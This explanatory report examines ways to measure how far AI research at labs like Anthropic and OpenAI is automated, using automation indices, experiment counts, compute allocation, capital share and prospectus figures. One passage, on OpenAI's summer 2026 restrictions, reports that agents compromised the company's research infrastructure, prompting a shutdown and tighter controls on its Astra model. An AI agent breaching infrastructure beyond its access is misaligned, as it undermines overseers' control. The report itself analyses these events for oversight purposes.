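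A scale with only a few steps can also exaggerate gradual change. Suppose people had to correct the agent twice during a typical task in February but only once in August, and the judge requires fewer than two corrections for "AI leads". Many tasks would then move into that category, although each had changed only modestly. The rise from under 1% to 26% could reflect small improvements across many tasks or a complete handover of some. Since over 64% of the work was one step below "AI leads" in August, another modest improvement could produce an even larger jump.

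One Claude model gathers the evidence and another rates it, and two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. Both might overstate AI's share of the work, for example by accepting an agent's confident summary of what it did or by missing the week of thinking that went into a researcher's one-line prompt. The rating model might also understate AI's share by taking a person's "looks good" as evidence of real supervision when the person had barely glanced at the work.

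Anthropic could measure these errors fairly easily. The researchers who did the work could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and another company's model could rate the same sample. According to Park, verification would require, among other things, a shared method and an outside check of the judge. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data.

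The index supports some conclusions even without such checks. If Anthropic used the same judge and instructions for both months, a constant bias would have inflated the ratings for February as well as August, so bias alone is a poor explanation for the growth from almost nothing to a quarter. A judge that greatly overrated AI's role would probably also have rated some work as fully autonomous, and this one rated none. It is reasonable to conclude that agents took over most of the execution in a substantial minority of Anthropic's research tasks within about six months, but the exact figure of 26% is much less certain.

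The index does not measure how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26% were a share of staff time and AI did that part instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI's help with tasks in the level below would increase the speed-up, depending on how much time each collaboration saves.

### Experiments per researcher

Experiments are closer to research results than code is, because a lab learns something from most of them. OpenAI began tracking the number of experiments per active experimenter in January 2025. The number rose through 2026 and reached its highest level in August.

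The measure covers only "active experimenters", so it leaves out the many "researchers", in OpenAI's broad sense, who run no experiments, although Fortune described it as experiments per researcher. Suppose 400 people run 4,000 experiments a month, or ten each. If the 100 least active, who ran two each, stop, the remaining 300 run 3,800, or almost 13 each, so the average rises by 27% even though the total falls.

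OpenAI notes that the increase in experiments is correlated with the adoption of Codex, and that its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025. Because Codex use and compute both grew over the period, either would correlate with the number of experiments, which makes the correlation with Codex hard to interpret. If researchers already had more experiments ready than the processors could run, new processors would have raised the number without any help from agents. But agents could account for most of the increase if researchers had been limited by how quickly they could prepare experiments.

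Data on how long experiments waited in the queue would help separate the two explanations. If waits grew even as the lab added processors, researchers must have been preparing experiments faster than compute was growing, as we would expect if agents were helping. Comparing early and late adopters of Codex would also help, since both groups had the same growing supply of compute. But the early adopters may already have been running the most experiments, so the comparison should use the number each person ran before adopting Codex as a baseline.

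A ten-minute test on a tiny model and a week-long run on thousands of processors also each count as one experiment. This could have affected the August record, because OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model that month, and some training and experimentation appears to have moved to other models. If the replacement runs were smaller, researchers could have run more of them on the same processors, which would have raised the count for reasons unrelated to automation.

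### Do the charts track research or just the models?

Anthropic's chart of code per person marks the releases of eight Claude models. The line turns upward in 2025, when Claude began running code and not just suggesting it, and steepens in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. This suggests that code volume, success rates and the automation index may mostly measure how capable the latest model is. A lab can make a more capable model by buying more chips and training a larger one. Its staff would then hand over more work to the model, and all three measures would rise even if research had not sped up.

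Mythos Preview might be an example. If it is much larger than its predecessors, some of the 2026 jump in Claude's abilities came from size. Later models of the same size might then bring smaller gains, and extending the steep part of the curve would overestimate future automation.

The objection matters little for measuring the extent of automation. If agents lead a quarter of the research tasks, they do so whether the model behind them is capable because of better ideas or more chips. The objection is a much bigger problem for anyone who uses the same charts as evidence of acceleration, because the charts would look the same whether better models were causing automation, automation was producing better models sooner, or both.

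The June essay does offer evidence that progress has sped up. The length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results show that the models are improving faster, but rapid growth in training compute could have caused much of it. Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold result as a gain in real training, because its size depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

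To attribute the acceleration to automation, researchers would have to estimate how fast models would have improved from the growth in compute and staff alone, and compare that with how fast they did improve. METR tried to do this at Anthropic, with access to unpublished evidence. It reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain.

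## What does the division of a lab's compute show?

A processor running a coding agent can't train a model or serve customers at the same time, so the division of a lab's compute shows how much other work the lab gives up to run agents. Token counts don't show this, because better software can raise them without the lab moving any processors from other work.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, describes how the company divides its compute among developing models, speeding up its own staff and serving customers in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. He says the compute employees use internally could serve billions of dollars' worth of customer demand. Teams explain what they would do with more compute, and managers weigh the likely returns. Anthropic guarantees model development a minimum amount of compute, even when that makes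 it harder to serve customers.

Giving up that much revenue is good evidence that Anthropic's managers value internal use. It is weaker evidence of automated research, because employees other than researchers also use the compute.

### What labs use compute for

The GovAI metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose include how much compute, in arithmetic operations, a lab devotes to each of seven uses. The table combines two of these uses, mid-training and post-training, as "later training".

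| Use | What the processors do | Likely effect if agents do more research |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Train a new model on very large amounts of text | No direct effect |
| Later training | Train the model further on selected data and practice problems | May grow if agents produce more training material |
| Experimentation | Test ideas, usually on smaller models | May grow if agents prepare more experiments |
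| Evaluation | Measure what models can do and how safely they behave | May grow if there are more versions to test |
| Internal inference | Run trained models for the lab's own staff, including coding agents | Should grow |
| External deployment | Run trained models for customers | No direct effect |

Internal inference is the most direct sign of automation because agents can't work without it. Automation could raise or lower the compute used for experiments. Agents that write experiment code quickly give a lab more experiments to run, but they also take up processors that could have run them. If a lab moved a tenth of its processors from experiments to agents, compute for experiments would fall while automation increased.

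The division of compute also depends on when it is measured. Labs plan pre-training runs months ahead and reserve hardware for them. When a run ends, the lab may let its agents use the free processors until the next one starts. Internal inference would then jump for a few weeks, even if researchers were giving agents the same kinds of work as before. An average over several months would be much less affected by these gaps than a figure for a single week.

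### Comparing internal use with sales

The GovAI paper recommends comparing internal inference with inference sales, which helps to rule out company growth as the cause of a rise in internal inference.

| | At the start | Whole company triples | Only internal inference triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Training, experiments and evaluation | 60 | 180 | 60 |
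| Total | 100 | 300 | 120 |
| Internal inference as a share of the total | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Internal inference per unit used for customers | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Internal inference rises from 10 to 30 units in both cases. If the whole company has tripled, a larger staff doing the same sort of work could explain the increase. If only internal inference has tripled, automation becomes a more likely explanation, because the lab has put much more compute into its own work without a matching rise in sales.

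The ratio could also rise for other reasons. Rao mentions that staff sometimes use models that Anthropic has not released. If staff switched to an unreleased model that needed three times as much compute per token, the compute used for internal inference would triple even if agents wrote no more tokens than before. The ratio could also rise if sales fell or engineers found a way to serve customers with less compute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that market conditions and pressure from investors can affect how a lab splits inference between itself and its customers.

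A flat ratio doesn't rule out automation. If the company in the middle column tripled its compute but hired only 20% more researchers, internal inference per researcher would be 2.5 times as high. Rapid growth in sales would have hidden a large change in how research was done.

This could easily happen at a company growing as fast as Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If total spending quadruples in a year, spending on a use with a constant share also quadruples. A rising ratio of internal to external inference is therefore more informative than a flat one, and dividing internal inference by the number of researchers would help whether the ratio is rising or flat.

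### Capital share

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose measuring the capital share of AI R&D:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100%

Total spending includes staff, compute and other costs. The reasoning is that a lab pays wages for researchers' work and spends money on compute for agents' work, so the capital share should rise as agents replace researchers.

A lab's compute costs can rise for reasons other than automation. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion a year on R&D compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $4 billion on running research agents, the share rises to 86%. The share would rise by the same amount if the lab spent the $4 billion on a larger training run, or if the price of compute rose by half and the lab bought as much as before. The GovAI paper acknowledges these problems,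 notes that waste can also raise compute costs, and recommends reading capital share together with the division of compute. That would at least separate spending on inference from spending on training.

Capital share could even fall during automation if people who can direct many agents become more valuable and labs compete for them. If the lab in the example spent its extra $4 billion on agents while higher salaries doubled its other costs to $4 billion, its capital share would drop from 80% to 75%.

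Even a lab with a high share would depend on human labour elsewhere to supply its chips and electricity. The paper mentions a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, of how far a process could sustain itself without human work anywhere in its supply chain.

Both metrics are fairly easy for labs to produce. Labs already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure, so they mainly need to sort it by purpose. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest software that labels jobs as they enter a computing cluster, and a second classifier for agent and chat logs. Capital share mostly requires ordinary accounting, and standard tax definitions of R&D could make companies easier to compare.

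Labs have much stronger reasons to keep the division of compute private. Competitors could use it to learn how large a lab's resources are and how productively the lab uses them, and many labs stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. The GovAI paper suggests that governments collect both metrics confidentially and possibly publish only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could conceal one lab pulling ahead. If one of five equally large labs raised its internal inference from 10% to 30% of its compute while the others stayed at 10%, the industry figure would rise only to 14%.

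### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published three measures in September 2026, one of which was compute allocation. The data cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers, so the share of all compute would be lower. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative division in which research that improves AI capabilities uses 64% of a lab's total compute and research that has little effect on them uses 4%. That 4% is about 6% of the compute used for both kinds of research, which happens to be almost the same proportion as the first lab's. Comparing one lab's share of R&D compute with another's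 share of total compute could make a difference in definition look like a difference in priorities.

Anthropic also cautions, IT之家 reports, that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. A team that spends a month examining a finished model for signs of deception may use little compute. One large training run could also lower the safety share for a week even if the safety teams did as much work as before.

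The bigger limitation for measuring automation is that the safety share describes what the research is for, not who does it. The share could be 6% whether people or agents did all of the safety research.

A second figure sounds more relevant. EconoTimes reports that about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to "AI-driven research and development". This figure calls for caution because the article is brief and doesn't define the term, and EconoTimes may have misread what Anthropic's 12% refers to. Even if the description is right, the figure could mean at least two things. It might cover only the compute that agents used to think and write, or it might also include the experiments they launched, which could use far more compute.

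EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has raised the possibility of limiting the share of compute available to research agents. Anyone setting such a limit would have to decide whether those experiments count toward it.

### Jobs that are hard to classify

Suppose an agent spends one processor-hour writing and checking a script, then starts an experiment that takes 1,000 processor-hours. Under GovAI's categories, the first hour is internal inference and the other 1,000 are experimentation. Even if agents launched every experiment at the lab this way, internal inference would make up only about 0.1% of the combined compute.

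Dean and Larsen propose logs that could connect the two. The record of each R&D job would identify any agent that started it and any jobs or agents that it started in turn. The lab could then report the compute that agents used directly and the compute they directed. The second figure might be a better guide to automation, since it would cover the part of research that uses the most resources. But it would depend on who launched a job, not on who thought of it. If a researcher designed an experiment in detail and asked an agent to start it, all 1,000 hours of compute would count as agent-directed.

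Another problem is that sources classify reinforcement learning differently. Rao calls it "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", meaning that the model works in a closed environment and a rule scores its attempts. The GovAI list counts it as post-training, while Dean and Larsen count it as internal inference, along with evaluations and the lab's own coding agents.

The choice of categories can greatly change the result. Suppose that, out of every 100 units of compute, a lab uses 5 for coding agents, 5 for evaluations and 20 for the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. Internal inference is 5% of compute by GovAI's categories, which count only the coding agents, and 30% by Dean and Larsen's, which count all three uses. If the lab moved 5 units from pre-training to coding agents, GovAI's figure would double to 10%, while Dean and Larsen's would rise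 to 35%. If it instead moved 20 units from pre-training to reinforcement learning attempts, GovAI's figure would stay at 5% and Dean and Larsen's would rise to 50%, even though agents had taken over no more of the research.

Agents that generate training data are even harder to classify. An agent might invent a new type of practice problem, which a researcher would otherwise have done, and then write a million variations that nobody would have written by hand. Dean and Larsen's logs would record whether the output of inference feeds into training, so a lab could report this work separately. But the logs wouldn't show how much human labour it replaced. Almost all the compute would go to writing the variations, even though inventing the problem type might account for most of the labour saved.

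A lab's automated research can also be recorded as external use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a lab could do AI R&D with its externally deployed models and bring the results back into the company, or it could use another company's models. Agents would be doing the lab's research in both cases, but the compute would appear as external inference, either in the lab's own records or in the other company's.

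Separating safety research from capabilities research requires a judgement about purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that governments or labs could use to limit the compute used to make AI more capable. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify everything correctly, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research escape the limit. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

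That is a sensible approach to limiting compute, but it would measure automation poorly because it would leave out decisions about what to research. Dean and Larsen's proposed public disclosure has a similar drawback, because it divides internal inference between capabilities and other R&D instead of showing it separately. A lab could move a tenth of its compute from capabilities experiments to agents doing capabilities research without changing the published division. The underlying logs would contain the change, so a simple fix would be to publish internal inference as its own category.

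Labs would also have to agree on units. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and an hour on one type is not equivalent to an hour on another. Dean and Larsen would convert everything into hours on a standard chip, whereas GovAI's metric counts arithmetic operations. Chips often perform far fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train a model, because they spend much of the time moving data. If a lab used half its chips to generate text and half to train models, and the first half performed a quarter as many operations, text generation would be 50% of compute by time but 20% by operations.

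### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

Events at OpenAI in summer 2026 show how quickly a lab can move compute between uses. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. On 7 August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run only in more secure research environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

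In the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the Astra decline. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed.

The percentages also make it possible to estimate how large Astra's share was. If *A* is the Astra allocation before the restriction and *B* is the allocation to all other models, then:

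0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

So *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models' share of the allocation fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only around 2%.

The restriction on Astra is close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI imposed it for security reasons, not because its researchers had lost interest in the model. OpenAI interprets the pattern as substitution, and some researchers told it they had found other uses for the compute. This interpretation is probably right, but there is no comparison group. Teams had been adapting to the July restrictions, so some of the 17.2% rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway.

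The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the episode as a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction may have done little to slow AI research overall, but OpenAI was trying to contain a particular model, and a nearly constant total doesn't mean it failed to do that. Lifland argues more generally that if a lab delays training runs but keeps improving its methods, the improvements can accumulate and produce a burst of progress when training resumes. Researchers who moved from Astra to other models might have found techniques they could later apply to Astra.

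A reader who saw only the Astra figure might have concluded that OpenAI had cut this kind of training by more than half, and one who saw only the total might have thought nothing had changed. Even together, the figures don't show how much the change hurt OpenAI's research, because an hour spent training a weaker model may contribute less to that research than an hour spent on Astra.

The purpose of the work had also changed. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute in Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. Dividing compute by technique would count those runs as training, along with runs meant to make Astra more capable, while dividing it by purpose might count many of them as safety work.

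The same caution applies to internal inference. If a lab paused a training run and its agents used more compute the following week, the increase would more likely be due to the freed processors than to a sudden advance in automation. To distinguish between these causes, an observer would need figures for the lab's total compute and for each category of use, from before the pause until well after training resumed.

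## What can outsiders infer from cloud bills, company accounts and data centres?

Few outsiders see how a lab divides its compute. But labs rent much of it from companies that publish accounts, satellites can photograph the data centres, and some labs now have to publish accounts of their own. Outsiders can use these sources to estimate fairly well how much compute a lab has, but they can infer much less about what the lab does with it.

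| Source | What it measures | When it arrives | Does it separate research from service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | Computing power sold worldwide | Every quarter, often before the chips are running | No |
| Data-centre capacity | Power and chips at a site | Usually within months | Rarely |
| Cloud contracts and suppliers' accounts | What a lab pays or has promised to pay | From years before the use to months after it | No |
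| A lab's own accounts | Compute costs and revenue | One to four months after the period ends | Roughly |
| Leaked bills and accounts | Varies | Unpredictably | Sometimes |

Chip sales are the broadest source of evidence. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip sales limit how fast the whole industry can expand, but they don't show which lab got the chips. They are also an imperfect guide to how many agents the chips can run. According to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 77% more agent work.

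Contracts name the lab, but they mostly cover future compute. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely cannot cancel. Its entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $9 billion.

Suppliers' accounts can show how much of a contract has started. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the example of Meta's $14.2 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 listed two customers that each brought in more than 10% of its revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have brought in less than 10%, which means it was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the rate the contract will eventually reach.

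Estimating compute from spending has become harder. In August 2025, long-term rentals cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Google later agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are newer chips, as Epoch presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and Google will pay around $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent. An outsider who applied the 2025 price to Google's payments would then overestimate the compute about threefold.

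### How Epoch AI estimates a lab's compute

Epoch AI's estimates cover the compute that five developers use, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic rent. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines by a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest of the five to estimate because the company has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses. This was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch then has to work out which chips used that power. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a megawatt runs nearly 700 of them. A newer GB200 draws about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides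 about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation.

Several of these inputs are uncertain. OpenAI rounded its power figures, for example, and Epoch allows a 10% chance that they include cooling and other building loads. So Epoch runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, and reports the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

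| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | A major uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Which chips the power was running |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Its total power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its share of Meta's chips |
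| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | How much of a new site was running |

The SpaceXAI figure comes from Epoch AI's methodology page. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the other labs.

Epoch also estimated OpenAI's compute from the company's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Annual spending is a rough guide to capacity on a given day, especially when capacity is growing several-fold a year.

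The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI may have had an incentive to understate a competitor's compute. The figure would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips, many of them designed by Amazon and Google, may have been cheaper.

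For Google DeepMind, the problem is separating the lab from its parent. Epoch estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models and research accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

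Epoch acknowledges that the two percentages are mostly guesswork, and they affect the result more than the number of chips does. If DeepMind's shares were 20% and 40%, the result would be about 1 million.

All of these estimates are of capacity, and Epoch doesn't model how much of it sits idle. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch published its end-of-2025 figures in September 2026, and Anthropic spent more than five times its 2025 quarterly average in the July–September quarter of 2026. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

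Such rapid growth in the number of chips apparently does not explain the faster AI progress at Anthropic. METR, which had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the company's acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Someone with only spending and capacity figures would have had no good way to rule it out.

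### What Anthropic's accounts disclose

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In it, the company reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the six months to 30 June and earning $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

The total was not much of a surprise. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had cited reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Press reports for 2025 were also fairly close. They put cloud compute at $6.8 billion, while *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala) reports that the prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, which may be a broader category.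 Leaks about total spending have therefore been fairly reliable, at least for Anthropic.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, most of the company's first-half compute bill went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers. A third of the bill is just under $3 billion, so the compute used to serve customers cost less than 18% of revenue.

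An outsider who knew only the total compute bill could have badly overestimated how much of it went to serving customers. In June, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% for the second quarter. Counting the entire first-half compute bill as a cost of serving customers gives a similar figure, 45%. If only the part that the filing attributes to serving customers is counted, more than 80% of revenue is left. Gross margin also subtracts other costs, so the comparison isn't exact, but those costs would have to be very large to explain the gap.

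Anthropic spent more than half of the $8.945 billion, or over $4.47 billion, on R&D compute in the first six months of 2026. That is more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, it spent on R&D compute in all of 2025. The growth was therefore not just a result of serving more customers. But the R&D total combines training runs, experiments and coding agents, and any of them could have caused the increase.

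The text of a prospectus can be informative even where the numbers aren't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as presenting "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This is evidence of the company's intentions, though a prospectus is also written to attract investors.

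Public accounts will now arrive regularly, but with a delay. Anthropic's first filing appeared nearly four months after the period it covered. Anthropic amended it on 2 November with accounts to 30 September, a delay of about a month, according to the investment research site Sacra. Quarterly totals also combine three months of spending, so if a lab doubled its agents' compute in September, the quarterly total for those agents would rise by only a third.

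### OpenAI and the Chinese labs

OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus confidentially, so the public can't read it yet. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, writes that the company's listing is now expected in 2027. For now, outsiders can use leaked accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, first reported by the journalist Ed Zitron, which shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, but that amount can't all be counted as compute because OpenAI also shares revenue with Microsoft.

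The most detailed public breakdown of OpenAI's research compute is two years out of date. Epoch estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which around 10% went to the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. OpenAI still made little use of coding agents that year, and an outsider could not have separated that use from the rest of the 90%.

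Newer figures update OpenAI's total R&D compute spending but don't show how much of it went to final training runs. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion in cloud spending, or roughly $8 billion, went to R&D. Greg Brockman, its president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, the R&D compute budget has grown fivefold since 2024, and final training runs could now be a much larger or smaller share of it.

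Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch used their prospectuses to check whether OpenAI's 2024 pattern was unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared each company's R&D compute spending with the cost of training the models it released about a quarter later. They estimated that cost by dividing the number of operations in each training run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share would also be around 12% without its video models.

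Most R&D compute probably goes to work other than final training runs, even at labs that can copy ideas from the leaders. The release of new models is the most visible part of AI development, but it accounts for a small part of the spending. Agents could take over much of the remaining work without changing the size or number of final runs, so outsiders may not be able to detect this automation from model releases.

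The prospectuses also allow a rough test of whether capital share is a sign of automation. Epoch's breakdown can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs, so the last row shows R&D compute as a share of all spending other than inference.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
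| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other costs | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| R&D compute as a share of non-inference spending | 59% | 51% | 60% |

OpenAI reportedly spent $19 billion on R&D in 2025, so its $8 billion of R&D compute gives a capital share of about 42% by the usual definition. Z.ai's capital share is about the same as Anthropic's, although Anthropic's models were much better at research work. Z.ai's figure may also be too low, because it leaves out computing equipment that the company owns. These percentages are unlikely to rank the labs by how much research they had automated, but changes at a single lab might still be worth watching.

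### What a cloud supplier can see

A cloud supplier knows much more than it publishes. It has to track what it rents out, so it knows which types of chip a lab rents and for how many hours, how the network connects them, and what the lab pays. It can also measure how much data flows between the chips and how much power they draw.

A supplier that looked at patterns of chip activity could probably make a fair estimate of how much of a lab's hardware was used for large training runs and how much for serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular rhythm for weeks and send little to the outside world. Chips that serve customers tend to work in small groups, and they usually get busier during office hours.

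Research agents are much harder to pick out. A coding agent uses chips in almost the same way whether it works for a lab's researcher or for a customer, and a model making practice attempts during reinforcement learning produces similar activity. If researchers' and customers' requests both pass through the lab's own servers, the supplier may not be able to tell where either came from. Contracts and encryption generally keep the supplier from reading the text, and even the text might not show whether a person or an agent thought of the experiment.

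The supplier knows more about customers who buy a lab's models through the supplier's own marketplace. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each company can measure the sales in its own marketplace, so it knows that the compute used to serve those customers is not being used for Anthropic's research. It can't do this for customers who buy directly from Anthropic.

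A lab's cloud bill is less informative than the supplier's technical records, because labs reserve much of their capacity for years at a time and pay for it whether or not they use it. If Anthropic moved 10,000 reserved chips from training to research agents, its bill would stay the same.

Suppliers will see less of how labs use compute as labs build their own data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes plans for its own data centres and up to $567 billion of spending on compute. When a lab owns a data centre, the chip maker still knows how many chips it sold, and the power company knows how much electricity the site uses. But no outside company would routinely have hourly records of how groups of chips were working, so outsiders would need the lab's cooperation or technical proof of what the chips had done.

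Owning hardware doesn't always make a lab's total capacity harder to estimate. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in Epoch's table, even though SpaceX owns most of the hardware, because most of it was at two well-documented sites. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because those labs share hardware with advertising and other businesses. But when a lab owns its hardware, there is no outside provider that can observe how it uses the capacity.

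### How much of OpenAI's compute do its research agents use?

With total spending from outside sources and one set of figures from OpenAI, it is possible to estimate how much of the company's compute budget goes to running agents for its researchers:

share = researchers × average daily use at API prices × (cost ÷ API price) ÷ total daily compute spending

Total spending is the easiest term. The planned $50 billion for 2026 averages $137 million a day.

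OpenAI's figures on agent use don't include the size of its research organisation, so the number of researchers has to be an assumption. Between 1,000 and 3,000 seems plausible, with 2,000 in the middle.

OpenAI gave a median of more than $600 a day in August and a 90th percentile of more than $7,000, so average use was at least $940 a day. The true average depends on the heaviest users. If use followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of people's spending form a bell curve, the average would be about $3,800. But that distribution includes some people who use more than $50,000 a day, and the highest figure reported by November was $23,000. Capping each person's use at $23,000 lowers the average to about $2,500.

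The remaining term corrects for the difference between the API price and what the tokens cost OpenAI. In 2025, the compute for serving customers cost around 60% of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's filing implies less than 18% for the first half of 2026. Cost as a share of API price is probably lower than these percentages, because free users add costs but no subscription revenue, and many subscribers pay less per token than API customers do. A reasonable range is 10% to 60%.

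| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Average daily use at API prices | $940 | $2,500 | $3,800 |
| Cost as a share of API price | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Daily cost to OpenAI | $94,000 | $1 million | $6.8 million |
| Share of total compute spending | 0.07% | 0.7% | 5% |

The high estimate is more than 70 times the low one. The number of researchers contributes a factor of three to that range, average use a factor of four, and cost relative to price a factor of six. So the biggest unknown is how much OpenAI pays to produce a token, which can't be determined from its usage figures or its total spending. Comparing the API value with the compute budget without first converting price to cost would give 3.7% in the middle case, about five times too high.

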